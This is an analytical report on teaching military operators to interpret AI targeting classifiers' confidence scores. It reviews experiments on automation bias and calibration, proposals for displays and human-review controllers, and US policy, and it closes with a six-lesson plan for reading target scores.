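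Some evidence also comes from *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), which analysed 227 radiologists who had diagnosed chest X-rays with and without AI. Those who were less accurate on their own gained more from AI, but this link became statistically significant only when Martin allowed for differences in calibration, which fits the idea that calibration has a separate effect. In an earlier experiment with online volunteers, people whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from AI than others of equal ability. Neither result shows that a course would produce the same benefit, because well-calibrated people may differ from others in many ways.

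People can have some sense of how well they are doing without acting on it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants were generally more confident when their answers were more complete, but neither their confidence in themselves nor their confidence in the AI predicted how often they checked its answers.

There is also a mathematical limit to how much operators can gain from knowing their own accuracy. If there are only two labels, either the operator or the classifier must be right whenever they disagree. Over many disagreements, it is better to follow whichever is right more often on vehicles of that kind. An operator who is right 60% of the time but feels 80% sure will wrongly overrule a classifier that is right 70% of the time and displays 0.70. Calibration training could correct that mistake.

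Suppose the operator is right 80% of the time and knows it, while the classifier is right 70% of the time but displays a confidence score of 0.90. The operator will defer to the classifier and do worse. An overconfident operator who felt 95% sure would have kept the better answer. The calibrated operator lacks the classifier's tested accuracy, which can't be learned from practice questions about city populations.

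A course that lowers analysts' confidence in all their judgements could make them more likely to defer to a classifier that is less accurate than they are. After the commercial course, the Canadian analysts were right on 76% of true-or-false questions but felt only about 62% sure. An analyst with the same averages when identifying vehicles would defer to a classifier that displayed 0.70 and was right 70% of the time, even though the analyst was right 76% of the time.

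## AI education at West Point and short lessons on model failure

Another approach is to teach operators how developers build and test AI models and where those models tend to fail. The US Military Academy at West Point teaches every cadet some of this. In an experiment on identifying aircraft, its cadets followed an algorithm's wrong advice less than half as often as young civilians did. But cadets differ from civilians in many other ways, so experiments that randomly assigned people to short lessons provide better evidence on teaching, and their results have been mixed.

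### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets on West Point's compulsory international relations course to take a survey, and 236 finished it. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The civilians came from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and had done the same task in 2022 as part of a larger study.

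Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, using three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

After most of these first answers, participants received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their minds. Participants read on screen that some advisers had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" and that others were still in testing and training. Kahn and colleagues call these descriptions "high confidence" and "low confidence", but they refer to the adviser's testing record. Participants never saw a score for an individual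 aircraft.

The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right, so the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the one still in testing. Both were right about half the time.

### What the switching rates count

Kahn and colleagues report several rates, which use different measures:

| What the rate counts | Young civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, as a share of all rounds with advice | 23% | 14% |
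| Changed their answer, on a second measure that the paper does not define | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to the AI's right answer, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

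The first row comes from the paper's summary tables and the second from its text, where the figures are about half as large. One possible reason is that they include only switches to a wrong answer, but this is a guess.

The comparison between well-tested advisers and those still in testing uses the undefined measure. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. For the young civilians, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made no significant difference in either group. The cadets' two figures can be compared with each other but not with the 14% in the first row.

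The third and fourth rows describe the same mistake with different denominators. The 9.0% and 3.9% in the third row appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. The fourth row is the best estimate of how often each group followed bad advice. For that row, the researchers used only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. The 95% intervals, 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians and 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets, do not overlap.

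Kahn and colleagues call the last row "algorithm aversion" and conclude that cadets were as likely as civilians to reject correct advice. But the measure seems to include people who already agreed with the AI. Someone who identified every aircraft correctly at first sight would never need to switch, but would still score about 50% for aversion. The researchers acknowledge that people may have kept an answer because they were sure of it.

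A rough calculation suggests that the cadets may have used correct advice better than the civilians did. If the AI was right in half of the cadets' 516 easier rounds with AI advice, they switched to its right answer 29 times. If their first answers were also as accurate as in practice (77%), about 59 of those answers were wrong when the AI was right, so the cadets accepted its correction about half the time. The same calculation for the civilians, who were 52% accurate in practice, gives about a fifth. The cadets' figure is uncertain because it would be two-thirds if the AI was right in ten more rounds and one-third if it was right in ten fewer.

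### Whether education explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' results, though they say they cannot prove it. West Point introduces all cadets to AI and its uses. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, and 14% of them answered both of the survey's quiz questions correctly, compared with 25 of about 9,000 people in the larger nine-country study. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while more civilians agreed than disagreed.

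However, the cadets chose to apply to West Point and the academy selected them, so attendance was not randomly assigned. Of the cadets, 72% were men and 59% were studying science or engineering, compared with 43% and 36% of the civilians. The cadets were probably also used to taking instructions seriously.

Cadets were better than civilians at the task before receiving any advice. The civilians scored 52% in practice, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Someone who can recognise the aircraft has less reason to listen to an adviser, human or machine. Adjusting for the practice score helps account for this difference, but five rounds are too few to measure one person's skill well.

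The three-year gap between the surveys also complicates the comparison. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising a wing shape does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person knows little more about AI now than in 2022. But they accept that wider exposure to AI tools since 2022 explains some of the cadets' higher scores on AI background. A civilian group surveyed in 2025 might also have been more sceptical.

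The paper's statistical model also provides evidence against AI education as the explanation. Within the two groups, people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. If knowing about AI had protected the cadets, those people should have done better. Neither trust in AI nor practice score made a significant difference. The analysis covered only 870 rounds, so it could have missed a modest effect. The measure of AI background is crude because it counts having used a translation app or a voice assistant.

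Cadets responded more to the adviser's testing record, which is encouraging because a well-tested system should be more accurate in real life. In this experiment, however, the record was unrelated to accuracy, so responding to it could not help them. In the full nine-country sample, civilians of all ages also switched significantly more often for a well-tested adviser, although by less than two percentage points.

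The West Point experiment gives some reason to think officers can respond to a statement such as "tested under these conditions", but it provides no evidence on how they would read a confidence score such as "military truck, 0.87".

### A little knowledge of AI

The nine-country study suggests that a little exposure to AI can make people more willing to follow its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the aircraft task to about 1,000 adults in each country. They scored each person from 0 to 1 on an index that combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it.

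People at the bottom of the index changed their answers after 20% of the AI's recommendations. The rate rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. Familiarity had the largest effect. The rate was 19% among people who had barely heard of AI, peaked at 29% as familiarity increased, and then fell to 22% among the most familiar.

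The fall in switching at the top of the index is less certain than the rise before it. The 16% seems to be the value of the fitted curve at an index of 1, but nobody in the study scored above 0.86, where the curve gives about 19%. The curve peaks at about 0.42, and the West Point cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the index, so this curve would place them near the peak. Kahn and colleagues instead describe them as further along towards good judgement. Either the cadets' low rate of switching has some other cause, or the curve does not apply to them.

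Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because it counts moves towards right and wrong advice alike. Horowitz and Kahn's more useful result is for people who did badly in the practice rounds. Among those with the least background in AI, about half of the switches that affected accuracy replaced a wrong answer with a right one, as blind switching would. The share was nearly 70% among those with the most background, who by this measure used the advice better.

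Nobody in this study received a lesson, and people who follow AI news may differ from others in ways that affect their choices. Much of the research on AI literacy has the same limitation. For example, *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education* (Pitts, Rani and Mildort, 2026) examined whether the link between trust and appropriate reliance among 432 programming students depended on the students' existing AI literacy. The surveys still give trainers a reason to test an introductory briefing before using it widely, since it could move operators from wariness to misplaced trust.

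### Caution and better judgement

A lesson can make people accept fewer wrong outputs just by making them accept fewer outputs overall. Suppose a classifier labels 100 vehicles as military or civilian, and 70 of its labels are right. An operator accepts 60 of the right labels and 20 of the 30 wrong ones. Because there are only two labels, rejecting a wrong one gives the right answer, so the 10 wrong labels the operator rejects bring the number of correct decisions to 70.

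If an operator accepts 60 right labels and 20 of 30 wrong ones, 70 of the operator's decisions are correct. After a lesson on how often AI fails, the operator might accept 50 right labels and 15 wrong ones, which reduces over-reliance but also lowers the number of correct decisions to 65. A lesson on where this classifier fails might leave the operator still accepting 60 right labels but only 10 wrong ones, for 80 correct decisions. The written warning about miscalibrated scores in the Singapore experiment worked more like the first lesson. Evaluating a lesson therefore requires the acceptance rates for both right and wrong labels, and many studies publish only one of them or only the overall accuracy.

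### Nine examples of success and failure

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, used a few cases to teach people where an AI fails. They recruited 150 online workers to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They built an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Workers could answer a question themselves or press a button to let the AI answer.

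A third of the workers first went through nine teaching examples. For each one, they

1. answered the question or handed it to the AI;
2. saw the right answer and the AI's answer;
3. saw two related questions that marked the limits of the lesson, along with typical words from that topic;
4. wrote a rule for themselves about when to rely on the AI.

They could reread their rules during the 15 test questions. The AI was right on seven of them. They could not see the AI's answer before handing a question over. A second group had no lesson but could see the AI's answer first. The table gives scores out of 100 for how closely the words of an answer matched the correct one.

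| | Taught with examples | No lesson, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Questions they answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions they handed to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |
| Share of questions handed to the AI | 55% | 49% |

The taught workers used the AI at least as often as the others, so the lesson did not work by making people avoid it. They were better at recognising questions they could answer themselves, but poor at choosing which questions to hand over. The AI scored 46.7 on the whole test, so a worker who handed over questions at random would have averaged about that. The taught workers' 50.7 was barely better, and the difference was within the margin of error.

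The comparison is somewhat unfair to the lesson because the second group had extra information at the test. Some people in that group may also have pressed the button when they already agreed with the AI, to save selecting the answer themselves. That would raise their score on the questions they handed over.

Only half of the taught workers wrote accurate rules, for example that the AI was good or bad at a particular topic. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as that it was "good at people" when it was good at musicians. Workers with accurate rules scored 62.8 overall and the rest 53.5. The rules may not have caused the difference, since more careful workers could have both written better rules and answered more questions correctly. Even workers with accurate rules often failed to follow them.

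A third group studied examples chosen and explained by LIME, a method that highlights the words that influenced a model's answer. Only 14 of those 50 workers wrote accurate rules, and the group scored 52.9 overall. Seeing why the model gave an answer seems to have helped workers less than seeing the limits of the topic the model was good at.

### Choosing the examples

Mozannar and colleagues chose their teaching examples using a simple model of how people learn. They assumed that a person facing a new case recalls similar teaching examples and gives more weight to the lessons of the closer ones. Suppose a new image has a similarity of 0.9 to one example that taught "rely on the AI" and 0.4 to each of two examples that taught "decide yourself". The totals are 0.9 and 0.8, so the person relies on the AI. If no example is similar enough, the person falls back on habit.

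An algorithm then builds the lesson one example at a time, adding whichever case would prevent the most mistakes. In the human trial, it had no information about the workers' own errors or habits. In simulations, knowing where people made their own errors made a large difference, while their initial habits hardly mattered. When the algorithm had both kinds of information, a 30-example lesson brought simulated people who had relied too much on the AI within about 6 percentage points of the best achievable accuracy. The gap was about 13 points when the algorithm did not know where they made their own errors, compared with 17 for people who had no lesson.

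To design a lesson on a targeting classifier, trainers would therefore need to know how operators do without it on the same images it was tested on, as well as where it fails. Operators should still rely on the classifier where they would do even worse alone.

For *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues collected this information before designing the lesson, recording how people performed alone and when they chose to use the AI. Software then searched for groups of similar cases in which people's usual choice was wrong, and kept only those large and consistent enough to teach. A language model described each group, and the software refined each description by finding cases the description wrongly included or left out. People learned the resulting rules before starting work.

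The researchers tested the lesson on two tasks. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in noisy images taken from a car, which is fairly close to checking a detector on drone video. The lesson raised the accuracy of people working with the AI by 5.2% compared with no lesson. It had no effect on the second task, which used multiple-choice questions. Showing people a recommendation on whether to use the AI, without the lesson, made their results worse.

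All participants could see how accurate people and the AI were overall, so the gain on traffic lights was in addition to any effect of that information. Part of the gain could still come from a general change in how much people relied on the AI. For example, if they had been using it too little, a lesson that made them use it more on every image would also raise accuracy.

### Stating accuracy overall and for similar cases

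The shortest lesson is to tell people a system's average accuracy. According to a speaker at the Origen Workshop who summarized several experiments, this changes how much people rely on the system overall, but the effect weakens once they have seen the system at work. Knowing the average accuracy does not help them tell right outputs from wrong ones, even with extra help understanding the figure.

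Behzad and colleagues tested a more specific statement in 2025. They asked 272 people recruited online to predict whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone. The other four had an AI that was right 80% of the time, and saw

- only its prediction;
- the prediction, after an explanation of what 80% accuracy means;
- the prediction with a confidence score;
- the prediction with the AI's accuracy on similar people, as well as the overall 80%.

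To produce the last of these, the researchers trained a second model on the first one's mistakes. It sorted people into groups by characteristics such as age or job and counted how often the first model had been right in each group. A display for a targeting classifier could similarly show how often the classifier had been right about trucks on open road and trucks under trees, if somebody had tested it on enough of both.

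Information about the AI's performance improved people's results. Those who saw a confidence score or the AI's accuracy on similar people were better at judging when to trust a prediction, so their improvement came from more than a general loss of trust. Seeing the accuracy helped slightly more than seeing the confidence score.

For half of the AI's errors, the researchers had made the information misleading, with both the score and the accuracy on similar people above average. Real information of this kind can also mislead. The second model was right only 66% of the time about whether the first had made a mistake. Participants were also told the correct answer after each of their 50 predictions, including those in the main test, so they could learn from experience as well as from the display.

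### Lessons that people find useful

People's opinion of a lesson is weak evidence of its value. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), online workers took a tutorial based on a model, then used the model's predictions to separate deceptive texts from genuine ones. Many found the tutorial useful, and one called it "very beneficial", but others could not understand why the model treated certain words as signs of deception. Adding guidelines and a statement of the model's accuracy did not significantly change how much workers trusted its predictions. They trusted its correct predictions more than its wrong ones, but this does not show that the additions taught them to do so.

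Liu and colleagues found a similar gap between opinion and performance when they let people explore a model's explanations interactively. People thought the AI's help was more useful, but their decisions improved little, and the explanations may have reinforced their existing biases. Students could likewise rate an operator course highly without making much better decisions.

### Failures outside the lesson

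Nine examples cannot cover every way a model fails. Mozannar's group taught nine of the AI's 11 topics and left the other two for the test. On the topics in the lesson, taught workers scored 56.8 and untaught workers 56.0. On the new topics, taught workers scored 70.9 and untaught workers 72.9. There is no sign that the lesson helped with new topics, but very few test questions covered them, so the margin of error is more than 10 points either way. When workers handed questions on new topics to the AI, the taught group scored 43 and the untaught group 57.

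Distribution shift creates the same problem in the field. Chiang and Yin found that people relied more on a model when the data was unfamiliar (*You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, 2021). They then studied short machine-learning lessons for people with no technical background (*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, 2022).

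An operator who has practised on a classifier's errors under trees knows precisely how it fails there, but not how it performs in snow. The general lesson that models fail on unfamiliar images covers snow too, but the operator can't learn from it whether snow is unfamiliar to this model or how much snow reduces its accuracy. To apply the general lesson, the operator needs a list of the conditions in which the classifier has been tested.

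## Proposals and rules for training operators

US rules require the armed services to teach weapon operators what an autonomous system can and cannot do, but they do not mention confidence scores. Several writers on military AI have proposed ways to address this omission. Some would teach soldiers statistics, while others would change what the screen shows or let software determine when a human must check its output. These proposals work only if someone has tested the scores against correct answers, but not all of them include such testing.

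### Teaching soldiers probability

War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, by the military pilot Daniel Eichler and the data engineer Ronald Thompson, describes a hypothetical soldier who sends a pocket-sized drone down a trail. The drone finds three men a kilometre away. The soldier's tablet gives them a 59% chance of being hostile, based on their location, activity and appearance. It offers three options: investigate further, pass them to a larger drone, or arrange a strike.

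Eichler and Thompson expect one soldier to read a confidence score of 59% as a coin toss and another to read it as a near-certainty. They propose basic classes in statistics and psychology, so that soldiers understand probabilities and know how their own expectations can distort their interpretation. They cite the 2016 US election, when forecasts gave Donald Trump about a 30% chance of winning. Many people took this to mean he could not win, and afterwards they blamed the forecasts.

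They would also give units "application translators", officers or sergeants who know computer science and statistics well. A pilot with a technical question can ask an experienced mechanic, but contractors build and maintain most military software, so its users have nobody to ask. The translators would explain the software, fix problems and pass feedback to the developers.

They explain the 59% as meaning that the group will be hostile 59 times out of 100 and not hostile 41 times. This is true only if the score is calibrated for groups like this one. Suppose testers calibrated it on recordings in which half the groups were hostile, but the patrol is in a district where one group in 20 is. By the odds rule for a changed base rate, a score of 59% then means a chance of about 7%, but a soldier who had learned the explanation perfectly would still think the group was probably hostile.

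It is also unclear which event the 59% refers to. If each man independently had a 59% chance of being hostile, there would be a 93% chance that at least one was hostile and a 21% chance that all three were. Men who walk together are probably on the same side, which would bring these figures closer together, but the soldier still needs to know which probability the tablet shows.

The label "hostile" is harder to test than "military truck". Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, distinguishes AI that classifies objects from AI that predicts what an enemy intends. Operators can in principle check whether the machine identified a vehicle correctly, so testing and calibration can justify trust in a classifier. An assessment of intent may still be open to dispute after the event. If the three men turn off the trail, nobody learns whether they were hostile, so testers cannot count how often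 a score of 59% is right.

The election example could also teach soldiers to excuse bad scores. An event with a forecast chance of 30% will sometimes happen, so one surprise does not show that the forecast was wrong. But if ten groups each score 59% and only two turn out to be hostile, the soldier should suspect the scores, because accurate scores would produce a result that low only about 1.5% of the time. A course on probability could include this test, but the translators are the more promising half of the proposal because they could apply it to a whole unit's results and ask the developer for the system's tested accuracy.

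### Showing the conditions with the score

In August 2026, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli made an opposing proposal in *Military AI*, an opinion article. The article describes an operator who has seconds to decide on a recommendation with a confidence of 87%, and who approves it without being able to interpret the number. In Oktenli's view, the machine made the decision and the human "supplied a signature", although the record shows that a human decided.

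Oktenli argues that "no training reliably calibrates a person against a number whose meaning shifts with context". A score of 87% is informative in conditions where the system has been validated, but tells the operator little or nothing in conditions it has never met, and it looks the same on the screen in both cases. Oktenli would therefore have the display show, with every score, the validated conditions and whether the present case falls within them. If it did not, or if calibrated confidence was too low for the stakes, the system's authority to act would automatically shrink and pass back to a human. An armed force could write this requirement into a contract and audit it, which it cannot do with an instruction to trust machines appropriately.

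The article offers no evidence about training, and the experiments support only part of the claim. Li and Steyvers's volunteers learned from immediate feedback to correct a consistent error. Nobody has tested whether people adjust when the meaning of the score changes afterwards, which is the case that concerns Oktenli.

Some evidence suggests that changing the display helps. The West Point cadets relied more on an adviser described as tested under the conditions of the task. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), a summary of a workshop for the US Army, describes a study by Karen Feigh's group at Georgia Tech. The group left an AI unchanged but showed people more of the information behind its suggestions. People did the task better, trusted the AI less, and were better at noticing its mistakes.

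Oktenli describes a confidence score as a measure of how well an input matches patterns the system has seen before. Softmax instead compares the labels with one another, so an unfamiliar vehicle can score highly. The display would need a separate check. Software can compare the sensor and viewing angle with the test records, but it cannot tell that most of the traffic is now civilian. On the mostly civilian road described earlier, the display could correctly read "within validated conditions" while a score of 0.90 meant a 32% chance that the vehicle was military.

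Reducing the system's authority is a clear rule for a weapon that can fire by itself. But in Oktenli's own example, the system only makes a recommendation and the operator already has the authority. The rule would therefore have to require something else, such as hiding the label, getting a second source of intelligence or referring the case to a more senior officer.

Warnings could also become too common to be useful. Four viewing angles, five kinds of weather and five kinds of terrain make 100 combinations. If testers covered 30 of them and a unit worked mostly in the other 70, operators would see the warning on most images. They might stop noticing it, or a commander might have it switched off.

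Operators would still need to learn what "outside validated conditions" means and how to respond. Oktenli's display could make that lesson much shorter, because operators would no longer have to remember the validated conditions.

### A standard for reporting uncertainty

In *Uncertainty Quantification*, a 2023 article for the US Air Force's Air University, Major Ayla Reed proposes a military standard that would attach a number for uncertainty to every piece of digital information. The number would stay with the information as it passed from a sensor to a model and then to a commander.

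Reed takes the idea from the science of measurement, where a result consists of a best estimate and a margin. If a result y depends on several inputs, each with its own uncertainty u, the usual formula for independent inputs is

u(y)² = (∂y/∂x_1)² u_1² + … + (∂y/∂x_n)² u_n²

Here ∂y/∂x_1 is how much the result changes per small change in the first input. Suppose software finds a truck's position by adding its measured distance from a drone, which has an uncertainty of 4 metres, to the drone's position, which has an uncertainty of 3 metres. Both derivatives are 1, so the uncertainty of the truck's position is √(16 + 9), or 5 metres.

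A label such as "military truck" needs a probability because its uncertainty can't be given as a margin in metres. Reed gives the example of drone video of a possible target. The sensor must be accurate, the video must be free of tampering, and the intelligence about where to point the camera must be sound. Suppose the chances of these three conditions being met are 95%, 99% and 80%, and a classifier scores the label at 0.87. If all four are independent, the chance that they all hold is 65%. Testers can measure the sensor's accuracy, but the 80% for the intelligence is somebody's opinion. Reed would keep the figure for each input so that a user with enough time could see where most of the uncertainty came from.

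Commanders would set minimum levels of certainty for different actions in advance. In Reed's example from space surveillance, software could update a catalogue by itself if it was more than 95% certain that it had matched sensor data to the right object. Between 75% and 95%, it would have to look for a match in signals intelligence or send the case to a human.

A limit of 95% protects as intended only if the scores are calibrated. Reed notes that there are many accepted ways to produce these scores, so two systems could give the same 95% to information of very different quality. The standard would therefore have to specify how to test the scores, and under what conditions. Reed accepts that calibrated estimates take more resources to produce as problems become more complex. For a large operation, the combined uncertainty might approach 100% and be useless.

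Reed also warns that people can misread well-calibrated figures and recommends testing each display on the people who will use it. Operators might need a different display than data scientists do, perhaps one based on the standard phrases that intelligence agencies use for probabilities.

Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania described another kind of display at the Army workshop, according to the National Academies. It shows a prediction set, which is a list of labels that is likely to include the right one. In the most common method, called conformal prediction, testers run the model on labelled images and calculate how badly the true label fits each image, for example by subtracting the true label's score from 1. They then find the value that 95% of the results fall below. If that value is 0.93, the display lists every label with a score above 0.07. A vehicle scored 0.87 for "military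 truck", 0.10 for "civilian lorry" and 0.03 for "bus" would appear as "military truck or civilian lorry".

Such a display would make the doubt hard to miss without requiring an operator to interpret a decimal. But the 95% is an average. If 4% of vehicles were ambulances, the list could omit the right label for every ambulance and still include the right label for 95% of all vehicles. The method also assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the test images. Roth presented a newer algorithm that works for overlapping groups and tolerates unexpected shifts, but it learns from a sequence of examples with known answers, which are seldom available in combat.

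### Using the score to decide what a human checks

*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, written by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff at the US Army War College, proposes using the confidence score to set the amount of human checking. They expect AI to find thousands of possible targets in satellite images during a major war, far more than analysts could re-inspect. For each detection, a controller would set how many stages of the targeting process a human must verify. The stages include finding and tracking the target, choosing a weapon, and checking for danger to civilians and friendly troops. A human would always make the final decision to fire.

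The controller takes two inputs, the AI's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The commander sets the tolerance with a dial. The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, a tolerance of 33 is half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 is half moderate and half high. Four combinations of categories therefore apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

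A rule for each combination sets the level of human involvement at 0 (minimum), 0.5 (moderate) or 1 (maximum). The controller averages the four. If the rules gave 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5, the average would be 0.5. A result below 0.25 means minimum involvement, one above 0.75 means maximum, and anything between means moderate:

- With maximum involvement, a human verifies the output of every stage.
- With moderate involvement, a human inspects the detection only if its confidence misses a strict threshold, and the assessment of danger to others only if that misses one.
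- With minimum involvement, AI handles everything up to the final authorisation.

Lowrance and colleagues treat the softmax output as the probability that the target is in the image. Suppose a detector is right about half the time on partly hidden vehicles but scores them at 90. If the score were an accurate 50 and the tolerance for risk were moderate, the controller would choose moderate involvement, the score would fall below the strict threshold, and an analyst would look at the image. At 90, the controller may choose minimum involvement. Even if it chooses moderate, the score may well pass the threshold. Either way, nobody would inspect the image until the final decision.

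If 400 detections scored at 95% skip re-inspection, the commander would expect about 20 errors among them. If only 70% are right, there would be 120 errors. The officer who authorises the strikes would have to find them using information that the AI had assembled, and might assume that somebody had already checked it. People would have checked the Air Force's missile detector less because its confidence scores were too high. Scores that are too low would send analysts so many detections to re-inspect that the backlog would return.

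Miscalibration could also persist. The paper suggests storing detections with moderate scores for review and possible use in retraining, but these would seldom include confident errors, so the model would rarely be retrained on them. A unit could reduce this problem by having analysts re-inspect a random sample of high-scoring detections. The paper already recommends spot checks of raw images for targets the AI missed.

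Lowrance's group chose a dial because commanders would find it hard to relate acceptable risk to a confidence threshold. But a setting of 70 on the dial does not correspond to a particular number of wrongly identified targets. With calibrated scores, a staff officer could tell the commander roughly how many errors to expect at each threshold. Reed cites a warning that apparent control over something users do not understand can increase automation bias, which seems to apply to the dial.

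The paper recognises that models fail on unfamiliar images. Its example is a classifier trained on summer pictures of exposed targets that then has to classify partly concealed ones in winter. Neither of the controller's inputs measures how unfamiliar an image is. But the design can take more inputs, so a developer could add one for whether the sensor, angle and season match those in the tests, and require maximum human involvement when they do not. This would put Oktenli's proposal into practice. Lowrance and colleagues had not yet tested their controller when they described it.

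Even with well-calibrated scores, an officer who has approved 95 correct targets may examine the next one less carefully. Pfaff, who helped design the controller, later endorsed an argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention.

### What official rules require

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires the services to certify that operators are trained in a system's capabilities and in the doctrine and procedures for using it. The services must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions.

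The directive does not mention confidence scores, calibration or a model's uncertainty. It uses "confidence" to mean the assurance the department gets from testing and training. A course could therefore satisfy the directive without explaining what a score of 0.87 means. But a badly calibrated score is a limitation of a system, so the services could teach the subject without a new rule.

Part of the directive resembles Oktenli's proposal. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must stop or prompt the operator for further input. Because these limits describe the mission, they do not require the weapon to detect when conditions differ from those in its tests, although the Department of Defense must monitor for changes in the environment that call for more testing.

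The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons, including those that point out possible targets to an operator, but excludes systems that are not weapons. So it is unclear whether its training requirements apply to software such as the Maven Smart System, which displays detections but does not fire anything. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

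The directive may have changed since. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June, ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year. It also ordered a curriculum on AI for national security staff within 120 days, covering how to use AI under the applicable guidance and AI's "capabilities, limitations, and implications for national security". The memorandum does not mention scores, calibration or uncertainty either. Some of the guidance will be in a classified annex.

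A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask what safeguards would accompany any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgement. Shorter testing would also weaken training, because instructors cannot tell operators how often a score of 0.87 is right if nobody has measured it. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" for autonomous weapons and military AI. The directive already uses this phrase without clearly defining it. The bill would add detail, such as requiring that human operators be able to supervise the systems.

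The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to train personnel to understand a system's capabilities and limitations and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Its training provision does not mention confidence scores, which can encourage that bias.

There appears to be no public account of what any armed force teaches operators of targeting classifiers about confidence scores. The closest is a remark by Eichler and Thompson, based on their experience in the US government, that users may receive a highly technical guide but little teaching on how the software works. They wrote it for a commission that closed in 2021, so practice may have changed.

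The US services may soon need new courses. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo about a planned headquarters for drones and other unmanned systems. The memo set 4 December as the date for giving the services direction on robotics career fields. Specialists in these fields could include the translators that Eichler and Thompson proposed, but the article gives no details of what they will learn.

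## A lesson plan for reading target scores

Six lessons could cover what an operator needs to know to read the score on a targeting display. They combine findings from research on calibration, advice-taking and the teaching of statistics. No published study appears to have tested the sequence, or any of the lessons in this form, on operators of a targeting classifier.

| Lesson | Statement to learn | Exercise | Evidence |
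|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Where the number comes from | The score compares the labels on the system's list. It is a chance of being right only if testers have checked it. | Turn three raw outputs into scores, change the temperature, then repeat for an object that has no label. | The mathematics is certain. Its effect on decisions is unknown. |
| 2. What it never covers | A score for "military truck" does not cover who is inside, who is nearby or whether an attack is lawful. | Sort ten questions about a strike into those the score helps with and those that need another source. | The statement follows from how classifiers work. The lesson is untested. |
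| 3. Measured accuracy | Find the score's band in the test table and use the share that was correct. | Read a table in which some bands have few cases. | Moderate, from a simulated rifle-mounted aid. |
| 4. Local share of targets | Count how many alerts out of 1,000 objects would be right here. | Draw the counts for a road with few military vehicles. | Strong for students. Military trainees took one test, straight after the lesson. |
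| 5. Unvalidated conditions | If the sensor, angle, weather, terrain or target type is not on the tested list, the table does not apply. | Compare image records with the list. | Strong that accuracy falls, weak that people respond well. |
| 6. Own judgement first | With enough time and a clear enough image, decide before looking at the score. | Judge with the caption hidden, record a confidence, then reveal it. | Mixed. Never tested on operators. |

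### The number and the test table

The exercise for lesson 1 ends with a tractor. The system has no label for tractors, but it gives this one a score of 0.94 as a military truck.

An explanation alone may not be enough. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) told 19 veterinary radiologists in plain language that an AI's confidence might not be a probability. The radiologists then had to answer ten questions about the task and the AI correctly before they could start reading X-rays of dogs. A red triangle marked every finding the AI scored at 0.6 or above. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 48% of findings scored 0.60 to 0.65, but only 20% of those scored 0.55 to 0.59. The small difference in score hardly justifies that gap, so the triangle itself probably swayed them. Lesson 1 should therefore also show how an alert appears or disappears when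 a developer moves the threshold.

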